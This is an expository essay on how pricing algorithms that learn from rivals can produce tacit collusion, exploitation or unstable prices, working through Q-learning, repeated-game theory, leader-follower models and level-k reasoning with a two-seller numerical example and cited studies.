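# When learning agents anticipate their rivals: tacit collusion, exploitation and instability in shared markets

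## Markets in which agents learn how rivals react

Many sellers now use software to set their prices. A typical program reads competitors' prices from their websites, records the profit it has made at each of its own prices, and switches to another price when doing so looks more profitable. If a competitor also uses such a program, the profit from any price depends on how the competitor's program responds. A program that learns from its own profits therefore learns indirectly how its rival reacts. The same is true of programs that trade securities when other programs respond to their orders.

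Nobody knows exactly how common this is, because firms do not publicly report whether they use such software. *Who Uses AI for Pricing?* (2026), a Kansas City Fed bulletin by Adams, Liu and Miller, counts job advertisements instead. The share of US pricing jobs that called for AI skills rose more than tenfold between 2010 and 2024, and larger firms were much more likely to advertise such jobs.

Harrington (2019), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, imagines two online booksellers with the same stock. Each manager, unhappy with thin margins, installs a learning program without understanding how it works or knowing that the other has done the same. Profits dip a little at first. Then prices and profits rise, both managers keep the software, and customers pay more even though the managers have never spoken to each other.

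One program might instead have worked out the other's pricing rule and profited from it. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accuses Amazon of something similar. According to Fortune (2023), the FTC's complaint describes a tool code-named Project Nessie, which predicted where other shopping sites would follow an Amazon price rise, so that Amazon could raise prices there. Washington Monthly's *How Amazon's AI Algorithms Raise the Prices You Pay* (2026) reports that the FTC puts the resulting profit at over $1 billion between 2016 and 2018, and alleges that Amazon paused the tool in the holiday season, when customers or journalists might notice. Amazon defends its practices. If the allegation is right, the sites that followed may well have earned more too, in which case a seller can exploit a rival's pricing rule without making the rival worse off.

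Prices may also never settle. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen found an out-of-print book on fly genetics on sale at Amazon for over a million dollars. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) reports that one seller's rule set its price at 99.83% of the other's, while the other seller's rule set its price at 127% of the first's. Each full round of repricing multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.27, or about 1.27. The book reached $23,698,655.93 before a seller noticed. Both rules were fixed reactions to a rival's price and involved no learning.

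### A market with two sellers

A small example makes these outcomes easier to compare. Two sellers offer similar goods that cost nothing to produce. If seller 1 charges p₁ and seller 2 charges p₂, seller 1 sells

q₁ = 12 − 2p₁ + p₂

units, and seller 2 sells q₂ = 12 − 2p₂ + p₁. When seller 1 raises its price by 1, it loses two sales; one customer goes to seller 2 and the other buys nothing.

Seller 1's profit is p₁ × q₁, which is 12p₁ − 2p₁² + p₁p₂. To find the most profitable price against a given p₂, take the derivative with respect to p₁, which is 12 − 4p₁ + p₂, and set it to zero:

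p₁ = 3 + p₂/4.

If seller 1 cares only about the current round, this is its *reaction function*, the rule that gives its price for any price its rival charges. Software can follow quite different reaction functions, such as "charge 127% of the rival's price".

Suppose seller 2 starts at 6 and the sellers take turns applying the rule. Seller 1 answers with 4.5, seller 2 with 4.125, and seller 1 with about 4.03. Each seller changes its price by only a quarter of its rival's last change, so the prices converge on the one price at which neither seller wants to change, given by p = 3 + p/4, or p = 4. (The fly booksellers' rules instead made each change larger than the one before.) At 4, each seller sells 8 units and earns 32. This is the *competitive price*, or in game theory the Nash equilibrium of the one-round game. It is well above the cost of zero because the goods differ, so neither seller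 loses all its customers by charging a little more.

If the two sellers acted as one firm, they would choose the common price p that maximises what each earns, p × (12 − p). This *joint-profit price* is 6, at which each sells 6 units and earns 36, more than at a price of 4. But if one seller charges 6, the other can earn 40.5 for one round by charging 4.5, which leaves the first with 27.

Economists need a scale for how far a market has moved from the first price to the second. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, the paper that set off most of the current research with its simulations of learning sellers, use the *profit gain*:

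profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) / (joint profit − competitive profit),

with all profits per seller. If each seller earns 35, the profit gain is (35 − 32)/(36 − 32) = 0.75.

| Price of seller 1 | Price of seller 2 | Profit of seller 1 | Profit of seller 2 | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 32 | 32 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 35 | 35 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 6 | 36 | 36 | 1 |
| 4.5 | 6 | 40.5 | 27 | 0.44 |

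A price of 5 is halfway from 4 to 6 but yields three quarters of the extra profit. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) applies the same formula to prices instead, which would give this market a score of 0.5. The average in the last row can also mislead, because it looks like moderately successful coordination even though seller 2 earns less than it would under plain competition.

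### How a program learns what a price is worth

Most simulations use *Q-learning*, a trial-and-error method that Christopher Watkins proposed in 1989. The program keeps a table with a row for each situation and a column for each action. In a pricing game, the situation is usually the pair of prices from the previous round. If each seller can charge 4, 5 or 6, the table has nine rows and three columns, or 27 entries.

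Each entry estimates the total future profit from charging that price in that situation and choosing well afterwards. The program multiplies each profit by a *discount factor* δ for every round of delay, so later profits count for less. Two examples with δ = 0.95 give a sense of the entries' size. Earning 36 in every round for ever is worth 36/(1 − 0.95) = 720, and earning 32 is worth 640.

After every round the program revises a single entry, the one for the situation s it was in and the price a it charged:

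new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × best Q(s′)].

Here π is the profit just earned, s′ is the new situation, and best Q(s′) is the highest entry in that situation's row. The *learning rate* α, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the latest experience gets relative to earlier experience.

Suppose both sellers charged 6 in the last round, and seller 1's program now tries 5. Seller 2 stays at 6, so seller 1 sells 8 units and earns 40. Let the old entry for "charge 5 after both charged 6" be 700, the best entry in the new row 680, and the learning rate 0.1. The new entry is

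0.9 × 700 + 0.1 × (40 + 0.95 × 680) = 630 + 68.6 = 698.6.

So the program's estimate of undercutting fell, even though undercutting earned 40 and staying at 6 would have earned 36. It fell because undercutting left seller 1 in a position valued at 680, which reflects what happened in earlier rounds after seller 1 had undercut, including any price cuts by seller 2. Had that position been worth 720, the estimate would have risen to 702.4. The program has no model of seller 2 and no concept of retaliation, and it "anticipates" its rival only through numbers like the 680.

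A program that always picked the price with the highest entry might never try the others. Q-learning programs therefore *explore* by choosing a price at random with some probability, and otherwise pick the one with the highest entry. Exploring costs profit now but may uncover a better price for later, so programmers usually reduce the probability over time. Calvano and colleagues start with purely random prices and gradually reduce the randomness towards zero.

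Learning one entry at a time is slow. With the 15 possible prices in their simulations, the table has 3,375 entries, each of which needs many visits, and the programs take hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), an experiment in which people could let such a program set their prices, calls this kind of real-time learning impractical in actual markets. Harrington is less sure that slowness rules it out. In an early version of the simulations with only two prices, the programs took an average of 165,000 rounds to learn to collude, or 115 days at one price change a minute. A firm can also train its program in a simulated market first, though the program then learns how a simulated rival reacts.

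### When the rival is learning too

If seller 2 followed a fixed rule, Q-learning with enough exploration would eventually find seller 1's best reply to it. This guarantee requires an unchanging environment, so it does not apply when seller 2 is also learning and changing its behavior.

Suppose seller 2 always charges 6. Seller 1's program finds that a price of 4.5 earns 40.5 and settles there. Seller 2's program then starts to learn as well and arrives at 4.125, its best response to 4.5. Seller 1 now earns 32.06 at the same price, even though demand has not changed, and its table still reflects a seller 2 that charges 6. When seller 1 adjusts its price, seller 2's table becomes out of date too.

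Computer scientists call this *non-stationarity*. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes it as the fundamental difference between learning alone and learning among others, and notes that it invalidates the convergence guarantees of single-learner methods. For pricing, Harrington concludes that the programs may never settle, and that if they do, theory does not identify a single price at which they will. They could end at 4, at 6 or somewhere in between. Researchers have to run the programs to find out, and even when a run settles, it doesn't show why it settled at that price.

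### High prices, collusion and agreement

Suppose an investigator finds both sellers charging 6 and earning 36. The price is *supracompetitive*, meaning above the competitive price, whatever the cause. The government might have imposed a minimum price of 6, as in Harrington's example of high prices without collusion.

For most economists, collusion requires a *reward-punishment strategy*. For example, a seller might charge 6 as long as nobody has charged less, and charge 4 forever once somebody has. If both sellers follow this rule, one that undercuts the other earns 4.5 more in that round but 4 less in every later round. A seller that cares enough about future profits will therefore keep charging 6. Economists call it *tacit collusion* when rivals keep prices up through such responses without communicating or making an agreement.

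Learning programs can also end up charging 6 without any such strategy. Chica, Guo and Lerman (2025), in *Learning to Charge More*, prove that this happens with positive probability. Suppose both tables start at zero and both programs happen to charge 6 throughout the exploratory rounds. The entries for 6 grow, while the entries for lower prices stay at zero because an entry changes only when the program tries that price. Once exploration stops, both programs charge 6 indefinitely, and neither discovers that a price of 5 would have earned 40. The same proof works for a price of 4, so luck in the early rounds can also keep both programs at a competitive price.

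The two cases are hard to tell apart. The usual test forces one program to undercut for a single round and records how its rival responds. The rival typically cuts its price, and then both prices climb back, which looks like punishment followed by forgiveness. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the test on 1,024 pairs of trained programs and saw this pattern in nearly all of them. But when they forced one program to *raise* its price to the joint-profit level, the rival also cut its price in 960 pairs. They then calculated the best possible departure from the high price, with learning switched off, and found that it would have raised profit by 17.5% on average, so the apparent punishment was too weak to deter it. This is strong evidence against treating a single price-cut test as proof of collusion, at least for this kind of program.

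Some researchers think the distinction matters less than economists suppose. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) uses "algorithmic collusion" for any supracompetitive outcome, and cites the argument that high prices hurt consumers whatever strategy produces them. That is hard to dispute, but the distinction still matters for choosing a remedy. If prices are high because nobody has tried undercutting, a new seller who tries it may bring them down, whereas a working reward-punishment strategy serves to defeat such an attempt.

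Lawyers look for an *agreement*. As Harrington reads US law, neither the price of 6 nor the strategy that sustains it is illegal in itself, and courts almost always want evidence that the firms communicated. According to Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025), American law has relied on banning backroom deals to keep prices fair for well over a century. Harrington's two booksellers made no deal, so their managers would have a good defence in court even if their programs are colluding in the economist's sense.

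### What kinds of evidence exist

No one kind of evidence can settle which outcome to expect. Economic theory identifies prices that rivals *could* sustain, but doesn't show that any program would reach them. Proofs about learning rules go further, but Chica and colleagues, for instance, establish only a lower bound on a probability, derived from one particular sequence of lucky choices. Simulations show what programs actually do, but in invented markets. Most of them pit two copies of the same algorithm against each other, as *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) points out, and there is no evidence that real sellers use Q-learning much. Experiments with large language models test products that a firm could buy today, but the results shift with the wording of the instructions. Data from real markets record genuine prices, but the software behind them is usually hidden. *AI and collusion* (2026),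 by the UK's competition regulator, the CMA, reviews most of this material and finds "no overall consensus". Court cases can force companies to reveal how their software works, but slowly. The FTC's claims about Project Nessie will not reach trial until 29 March 2027, according to MLex's *US FTC-Amazon antitrust trial pushed back to March 2027*.

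## Theory of repeated competition: punishment, commitment and speed

Undercutting a rival in the two-seller market raises a seller's profit for one round, but a rational seller may still choose not to do it if it foresees the rival's response. Economists worked out most of the reasons decades before pricing software existed.

### Punishment after a price cut

How patient must sellers be for the reward-punishment strategy described earlier (6 until somebody undercuts, then 4 forever) to work? With a discount factor of δ, sticking to 6 is worth 36/(1 − δ), while undercutting is worth 40.5 + 32δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both by (1 − δ), sticking to 6 is at least as good if

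36 ≥ 40.5(1 − δ) + 32δ,

or δ ≥ 4.5/8.5, about 0.53. The threat is also credible. Once each seller expects the other to charge 4, neither can do better than charge 4 itself.

The discount factor δ depends on how quickly the rival can respond. With an interest rate r and rounds T years apart, δ is e^(−rT). At 5% a year, a seller would stick to 6 even if its rival needed twelve years to react, so impatience is rarely an obstacle to collusion for sellers that reprice daily or hourly. An exception is a seller that expects to leave the market soon.

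By the same calculation, the sellers can sustain a common price p above 4 if δ ≥ 9(p − 4)/(p + 28). A price of 5 requires a discount factor of 0.27, while a price of 7, which is more than the sellers would charge if they were one firm, requires 0.77. Sufficiently patient sellers can sustain any common price between 4 and 8. At 8 each earns 32, the same as at 4, so going back to 4 would no longer be a punishment. The threat of going back to 4 can also sustain unequal prices, such as 5 and 5.5, at which the sellers earn 37.5 and 33.

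This is an instance of the *folk theorem*, so called because game theorists knew it before anyone published it. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) summarises the theorem for pricing: any pair of prices that gives each seller at least its competitive profit can be an equilibrium of the repeated game. Charging 4 in every round is also an equilibrium, so the theorem explains how a high price can last but gives no reason to expect 6 rather than 4 or 5.

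Simplifying sellers' choices does not necessarily narrow the range of equilibrium prices. In the experiment in *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026), participants choose a complete pricing rule from a short menu before play begins and cannot revise it during the game. Every price level from 2, the competitive price, to 10 can still be an equilibrium.

### Price wars when nobody has cheated

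So far, each seller could see what the other charged. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, asked how a cartel could police itself when demand is uncertain. In their model, firms choose how much to produce and see only the market price, which falls if a rival secretly produces more but also if demand is weak. The firms therefore tacitly agree on a *trigger price*. When the market price drops below it, they all compete for a fixed number of rounds and then restrict output again.

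An example with the two sellers shows why they can't just be more forgiving. Let δ be 0.95, and suppose each seller gets a warning sign, such as poor sales across the market, whenever somebody undercuts. The same sign also appears by chance in one round out of ten. Undercutting still earns an extra 4.5, but it raises the probability of a price war from 10% to 100%.

A one-round war at a price of 4 costs each seller about 3.5 in present value. This is less than 4 because the loss comes a round later and because peace might have broken down anyway. The added risk of war therefore costs a seller that undercuts 0.9 × 3.5, or about 3.1, which is too little to deter it. A two-round war costs each seller about 6.3, so the added risk costs about 5.6, which is enough to make undercutting unprofitable.

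When price wars last two rounds, neither seller ever cheats. But chance still sets off a war after ten peaceful rounds on average, so the market spends one round in six at war. Both sellers can work out that the bad sales were almost certainly an accident, because neither had a reason to undercut. They have to fight anyway, because if they excused bad sales, a seller could undercut and blame the market.

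Occasional price collapses keep prices up in between, though an outsider might take them as a sign that the sellers had failed to collude. Online sellers can usually see each other's posted prices, so they have less need for triggers that set off these collapses. Difficulty observing rivals' actions is more typical of securities markets, where simulated trading programs have learned similar triggers.

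### Following a leader

A rival's response can raise prices without any punishment. Suppose seller 2 always charges whatever is most profitable against seller 1's current price, p₂ = 3 + p₁/4, and seller 1 knows this. When seller 1 raises its price by 1, seller 2 now goes up by 0.25, so seller 1 loses 1.75 sales instead of 2. It sells

q₁ = 12 − 2p₁ + (3 + p₁/4) = 15 − 1.75p₁

units, and its profit p₁ × (15 − 1.75p₁) is highest at p₁ = 15/3.5, about 4.29. Seller 2 replies with about 4.07. Seller 1 earns 32.1 and seller 2 earns 33.2, so both do better than at the competitive price. The follower gains more because it slightly undercuts the leader and picks up some of the leader's customers.

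This is usually called price leadership, or the Stackelberg model. The obvious objection is that if seller 2's price stayed at 4.07, seller 1 could cut its own to 4.02 and earn 32.3, a little more than it earns as leader. Seller 2 would lower its price in response, but this deters seller 1 only if seller 2 reacts before seller 1 has made much money from the cut.

Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, argue that unequal pricing speed solves this problem. In their model a slow seller sets its price once per period, while a fast seller can change its price within the period. Let α be the share of the period's sales that take place after the fast seller has responded. The slow seller then maximises

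(1 − α) × profit at the rival's present price + α × profit after the rival's reply.

Both sellers charge 4 if α is 0, and the slow seller charges 4.29 if α is 1. If the rival reprices twice as often and sales are steady through the period, α is one half and the slow seller charges 4.14.

These increases are small, but their size depends on demand. In Brown and MacKay's example, customers who leave one seller always buy from the other. Both sellers charge 1 and earn 1 when they are equally fast. When one can respond instantly, the slow seller charges 1.5 and earns 1.125, while the fast one charges 1.25 and earns 1.5625. Brown and MacKay developed the model from data on online retailers, where the fastest also had the lowest prices.

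It also gives a reason for speeds to stay unequal. With α at one half, the fast seller in the same example earns 1.21 and the slow one 1.08, while two sellers of equal speed earn 1 each. If both are slow, one of them would pay up to 21% of its profit to become fast. If both are fast, one of them would pay up to 8% to become slow, even though its rival would then earn more than it does.

*Dynamic Pricing Algorithms Consumer Harm and Regulatory Response* (2022) describes the slow seller as treating its rival's ability to cut prices quickly as a threat. Brown and MacKay still call the outcome competitive, even though customers pay more, because the fast seller always charges the price that earns it the most at that moment. A seller in the punishment scheme, by contrast, passes up 40.5 to avoid retaliation.

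If both sellers used fast programs with the rule p = 3 + p/4, the two rules would lead to the competitive price of 4, but Brown and MacKay prove that this is not an equilibrium. If seller 2 uses the rule, seller 1 does better by replacing its own rule with a fixed price of 4.29. Xu has a related result in *Tacit Collusion by Pricing Algorithm with Rule-Based Rivals*. When both sellers start with fixed rules and one switches to a learning algorithm, neither price falls.

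### Speed combined with commitment

The fast seller can do much better if it can also commit to replies that are not the most profitable ones at the time. Price matching is the simplest case. If seller 2 instantly copies seller 1's price p, seller 1 earns p × (12 − p) and picks p = 6, even if it cares only about the current round. The punishment scheme, by contrast, fails when one seller is short-sighted.

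The difficulty now is that seller 2 would rather charge 4.5 when its rival charges 6, so something must keep it from changing its rule. Brown and MacKay (2025), in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, think that pricing software partly prevents such changes, because firms rarely revise their rules even when the software changes prices quickly.

They then ask what a seller with both speed and commitment would demand. When their model is applied to the two-seller market with an instant response and full commitment, seller 2 adopts roughly this rule: charge 5.79 if seller 1 charges 6.37, and otherwise charge 3 + p₁/4. If seller 1 refuses, the most it can earn is 32.1, by leading with a price of 4.29. It earns the same at 6.37, so a tiny concession is enough to make it comply. Seller 2 then earns 39.3, more than half of the joint profit.

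| Situation | Price of seller 1 | Price of seller 2 | Profit of seller 1 | Profit of seller 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither has an advantage | 4 | 4 | 32 | 32 |
| Seller 2 is committed but not faster | 4.07 | 4.29 | 33.2 | 32.1 |
| Seller 2 is faster but not committed | 4.29 | 4.07 | 32.1 | 33.2 |
| Seller 2 is faster and committed | 6.37 | 5.79 | 32.1 | 39.3 |
| Both act as one firm | 6 | 6 | 36 | 36 |

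Commitment alone makes seller 2 the leader, with most of the benefit going to its rival, while speed alone makes it the follower. Combining them has a far larger effect than either alone and leaves customers slightly worse off than a perfect cartel would: the average price paid is 6.04 instead of 6, and total sales are 11.8 units instead of 12. Brown and MacKay prove more generally that such outcomes can be worse for consumers than collusion. The numbers in the table are an upper extreme, because a slower response or a less reliable commitment would weaken seller 2's position. The result also requires seller 1 to understand the rule it faces.

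### When both programs are temporary commitments

*Pricing Algorithms and Tacit Collusion* (Salcedo, 2016) studies a market in which both sellers can commit, but only for a while. Each seller installs a pricing program, discovers over time how its rival's program works, and occasionally gets to revise its own. The paper concludes that, within certain parameter ranges, such programs "inevitably lead to" collusion.

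Lamba and Zhuk (2022), in *Pricing with algorithms*, give a simpler model that makes the reason easier to see. Each seller uses a program, which is a rule that sets its price based on the rival's current price. Programs react almost instantly, but sellers can revise them only at random times, one seller at a time. If the only possible prices are 4 and 6, there are four possible programs: always charge 4, always charge 6, match the rival's price, or charge the opposite price. A seller that charges 4 while its rival charges 6 earns 40, and the rival earns 24.

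If seller 1 always charges 4, seller 2 initially earns 32 per round whether it installs "always charge 4" or "match", because matching a price of 4 means charging 4. But if seller 2 installs "match", seller 1 faces a program that will copy its price when its own turn to revise comes. Seller 1 would then earn 32 by staying at 4 and 36 by charging 6, so it also installs "match" and opens with a price of 6. Seller 2 loses nothing by choosing "match" and later earns 4 more per round, so charging 4 forever cannot be an equilibrium here.

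If seller 1 starts by always charging 6, the sellers still end up at 6, but they take longer to get there. Seller 2 first exploits this by always charging 4 and earns 40. Seller 1 switches to "match" at its next opportunity, which raises its profit from 24 to 32, and the remaining steps are the same as before. Lamba and Zhuk prove that with two prices and linear demand, as in this example, every equilibrium of the type they study ends at the joint-profit price. With more prices, the result is weaker. Both sellers earn more than under competition, and at least one eventually earns about half the joint profit or more, but the split can be quite unequal.

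Salcedo's result that collusion is "inevitable" holds in the limit where sellers almost never revise their programs. Lamba and Zhuk (2026), in *Supplemental Appendix to Pricing with algorithms*, point out how extreme this limit is. At an interest rate of 5%, even a discount factor of 0.5 between revisions would mean one revision every 20 years. With five revisions a year, the discount factor would be about 0.99.

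Their own result covers such patient sellers only because they assume that a seller's choice depends solely on the program its rival is running now (economists call this a *Markov perfect equilibrium*). When they let sellers condition on the whole history, a wide range of outcomes becomes possible again, as in the folk theorem, apparently including permanent competition. They reply that these equilibria are too complicated to be believable. In one of their examples, a seller that tries "match" must set off an irregular sequence that begins with thirteen consecutive choices of the low-price program.

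That is a reasonable answer, since it's hard to see why two firms would settle on such a sequence. The assumption that a seller can decode its rival's program seems more fragile. In this model, the seller can easily do so by trying each price once and observing the response. This works because the program depends only on the current price and doesn't change during the test. A Q-learning program with a memory of past prices meets neither condition while it is still learning. The argument is therefore more convincing for simple repricing rules than for programs that learn.

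### Taking turns

Even with all these restrictions, theory does not always predict a steady price. Maskin and Tirole (1988), in *A Theory of Dynamic Oligopoly, II*, study two firms that take turns setting prices. Each firm's price stays fixed until its next turn, when it chooses a new one based only on its rival's current price. The goods are identical, so the cheaper firm gets all the customers, and firms with equal prices share them.

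Their example has seven price levels, from 0 to 6, which are unrelated to the prices in the earlier market. Production is free. Total profit at these levels is 0, 5, 8, 9, 8, 5 and 0, so level 3 is the joint-profit price. If firms care enough about the future, there is an equilibrium in which both stay at level 3 and earn 4.5 each per round. If one drops to level 2, the other drops to level 1. At level 1, each firm randomises between waiting for the other to return to level 3 and returning first.

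A firm that undercuts earns 8 in the first round and nothing in the second. Its best move is then to return to level 3, which means a third round without profit. Had it stayed at 3, it would have earned about 13.5 over those three rounds. Raising the price isn't profitable either, because the rival would not follow and would take every customer. This resembles the punishment scheme, although the firms keep no record of who cheated. The second firm drops to level 1 because, with its rival at 2, that is more profitable than going back to 3 at once.

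The same market, with equally patient firms, has another equilibrium, in which prices never settle. One firm charges level 5, the other undercuts it at 4, the first goes to 3, and so on down to 0. At 0 neither earns anything, and each would like the other to raise its price first so that it can undercut. If the firms discount the future very little, the firm whose turn it is stays at 0 with a probability of about 30% and otherwise jumps back to 5, after which the undercutting starts again. This pattern is called an *Edgeworth cycle*, after the economist Francis Edgeworth, who described such cycles in 1925 for firms with limited capacity.

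A firm in the cycle undercuts at level 3, where the two could share the largest profit, because it correctly expects its rival to undercut next whatever it does. Maskin and Tirole describe mistrust here as "a self-justifying attitude". By contrast, at least one of the two fly booksellers' rules was a mistake that its owner would have wanted to correct. Each firm in the cycle averages about 2.3 per round, roughly half of what it would earn at a steady level 3. In the textbook version of this market, firms that set prices simultaneously would earn nothing. So prices that repeatedly fall to cost can still average above the competitive level.

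Maskin and Tirole offer a reason to favour the steady price. When firms discount little, the equilibrium at the price that maximises joint profit is the only symmetric one that they would never jointly want to abandon for another. But firms in a price cycle would have to change their expectations together to reach it, and the model includes no way for them to do so without talking.

The other models have the same gap. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which each is a best reply to the rest, so the theory assumes that each seller already predicts its rival correctly. The punishment scheme keeps prices at 6 if both sellers follow it, but a seller that starts at 6 while its rival expects 4 loses money.

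Brown and MacKay partly fill this gap in an extension of their 2025 model. Their slow seller doesn't know how its rival sets prices, or even that it has a rival. It adjusts its price in whichever direction raises its profit. The fast seller cuts its own price whenever the slow seller tries a lower one, so price cuts seem to attract few customers, and the slow seller gradually raises its price. This works because only the slow seller is learning, while the fast seller's rule stays fixed. When both try to predict each other, each seller's best price depends on what it believes the other expects it to do.

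## Theory of beliefs about beliefs: when anticipation settles and when it does not

When the two sellers took turns responding to each other, their prices fell from 6 to 4.5, 4.125 and then 4.03, approaching the competitive price of 4. A seller can also work out these steps before a round begins. If seller 1 charges 4.03 because it thinks seller 2 expects it to charge 4.5, it is acting on a *higher-order belief*, a belief about what its rival believes.

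The reasoning doesn't have to start from a price of 6. If seller 1 knows only that seller 2's price lies between 2 and 6, its own best price lies between 3.5 and 4.5. If seller 2 can work that out, its best price lies between 3.875 and 4.125. Each step cuts the range to a quarter of its width, so if both sellers are rational, each knows the other is rational, and so on without end, both must charge 4. Sellers who think about one round at a time cannot keep the price at 6 by reasoning through more steps. They need repetition or commitment, which let one seller's price affect what the other charges later.

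### How many steps people take

Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, measured how far people follow such chains. She asked groups of 15 to 18 people to pick a number from 0 to 100 and gave about $13 to whoever came closest to two thirds of the average. If the others pick at random, their average is about 50 and the best choice is about 33. If the others all pick 33, the best choice is about 22, and the chain continues down to 0, the only equilibrium.

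Nobody picked 0 in the first round. The average was about 37, so the best choice would have been about 25. Almost half of the choices were close to one or two steps of reasoning from 50, and at most a tenth were at three steps or more.

Each group played four rounds, and the numbers people chose fell. In one group the average went from 37.7 to 3.2. Nagel found that people were not learning to reason more deeply, since the most common choice stayed two steps of reasoning from the previous round's average. She thinks they instead noticed whether they had aimed too high or too low and corrected for it, which fits about 73% of their adjustments. A group can therefore approach an equilibrium even if none of its members could have worked it out.

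In the simplest version of this theory, *level-k thinking*, each player assumes that everyone else reasons exactly one step less. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, assume instead that players expect a mixture of all the lower levels. The share of people who take k steps is

f(k) = e^(−τ) τ^k / k!,

where τ is the average number of steps. A value of about 1.5 fits data from many games. It implies that 22% of people take no steps, 33% take one, 25% take two and 13% take three.

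This changes the prediction for the two sellers. Suppose a seller who takes no steps charges 6, so one who takes a single step charges 4.5. A seller who takes two steps expects to meet the first type 40% of the time and the second type 60%, so it expects an average price of 5.1 and charges 4.275 in reply. Even sellers who take the most steps charge about 4.18, because they correctly expect some rivals to be naive. The average price across all sellers is about 4.72, well above the competitive price even though nobody is colluding. But this result depends on the price naive sellers charge. If they charged 2 instead of 6, the average would be below 4.

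### When the steps settle

Each step multiplies the distance from equilibrium by the slope of the reaction function, which is 1/4 for the two sellers. The process settles if the slope is between −1 and 1, so it also settles in the guessing game, where the slope is 2/3. Nagel ran other sessions in which the target was 4/3 of the average, and there the guesses moved away from zero. By the fourth round, 68% of participants chose 100.

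A negative slope makes each step overshoot. Suppose four farmers decide how much wheat to grow. The market price is 22 minus the total harvest, and growing q units costs q²/4. A farmer who expects each of the others to grow x units earns

q × (22 − 3x − q) − q²/4,

which is highest at q = 8.8 − 1.2x. The slope is −1.2, and the equilibrium is 4 units each.

If every farmer expects the others to grow 4.5 units each, they all grow 3.4. If they then expect each year's crop to match the last, they grow 4.72 the next year, then 3.14, then 5.04. Eventually they alternate between growing nothing and growing 8.8 units each, which is enough to make the wheat worthless.

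Farmers who anticipate this don't necessarily do better. One who anticipates the others' first reaction grows 4.72 instead of 3.4, and one who anticipates the next reaction grows 3.14. Camerer and colleagues note the same defect of strict level-k thinking in a market-entry game, where players at odd and even levels make opposite choices. A mixture of expectations makes the swings smaller. With τ at 1.5, farmers who take one, two, three and four steps of reasoning grow 3.4, 4.19, 4.06 and 4.04, respectively.

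Caution has a similar effect. If the farmers move only halfway to their best reply each year, each year's deviation from equilibrium is −0.1 times the last, and output settles almost at once.

Adjusting prices too sharply can also destabilize an otherwise stable market. Suppose each of the two sellers changes its price by a fixed multiple, or step size, of 12 − 4p₁ + p₂, where p₁ is its own price and p₂ is its rival's. This expression is the rate at which the seller's profit rises with its own price. With a step size of 0.1, prices of 4.1 and 3.9 become 4.05 and 3.95. With a step size of 0.5, they become 3.85 and 4.15, then about 4.23 and 3.78, and the gap keeps growing. The market is stable only for step sizes below 0.4. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) shows that fixed step sizes can even cause chaos in very well-behaved games, and that finding a safe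 one takes knowledge of the whole system, which separate learners don't have.

Learning settles more easily in some markets. *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (2026) studies programs that learn a price without conditioning it on what rivals did, and they reach the competitive price however fast they learn. Their market is a prisoner's dilemma, where the low price is always more profitable for a single round, so the programs cannot overshoot it. *Learning under Opponent Unawareness in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Games* (2026) gives conditions under which learners reach an equilibrium without knowing that they have opponents, and applies them to firms that choose output while prices adjust slowly. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a survey, concludes that the class of games in which learning leads to a Nash equilibrium "is not well understood".

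### Learning that stays irregular

In *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002) simulated two players learning rock-paper-scissors. The better a move does relative to a player's average, the more often that player uses it. In equilibrium, both would play each move a third of the time.

The players' strategies never settle at the equilibrium. When a tie pays nothing, they circle it in a regular pattern. The researchers then made ties worth a small amount ε to one player and −ε to the other, so that one player's gain was still the other's loss. They tested five starting points for chaos, in which tiny differences grow exponentially and make long forecasts impossible. Three of the five were chaotic with ε at 0.25, and four with ε at 0.5. On average, the players still earned the same as in equilibrium, but their payoffs varied more from one round to the next.

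Sato and colleagues argue that we should expect chaos from capable players. If a rival's strategy moves in a regular cycle, a player who can extrapolate even crudely will profit from it. They conjecture that sufficiently sophisticated learners will either reach equilibrium or behave chaotically, since neither leaves anything to exploit.

This is plausible for rock-paper-scissors, where being predictable can only hurt, but less convincing for prices. In the running example, a seller that predictably follows a price leader earns 33.2, compared with 32 at the competitive price, so it has no reason to become unpredictable.

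*Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (Galla and Farmer, 2011) examines how common such behaviour is. It uses two-player games with 50 moves per player and random payoffs, and varies how strongly the players' interests conflict. These players also learn from past payoffs, but gradually forget them. Learning usually settled when the game was close to zero-sum and memories were short, and tended to become chaotic when the two players' payoffs were unrelated and memories were long. Sato and colleagues' players never forget, which helps explain why they fail to settle even in a zero-sum game.

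For a given degree of conflict, the outcome depends mainly on the ratio α/β, where α is the rate of forgetting and β is how strongly players favour the moves that have done best. A low ratio makes chaos more likely. Experiments with people suggest a ratio of about 0.03, which could put human learning in or near the chaotic region. But Galla and Farmer caution that those experiments used games with only a few moves.

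In their chaotic games, payoffs alternate between quiet periods and bursts of large changes, much like volatility in financial markets. They suggest that such bursts may be a general property of complicated games. The resemblance alone is weak evidence, because other things, such as bursts of news, could produce the same pattern.

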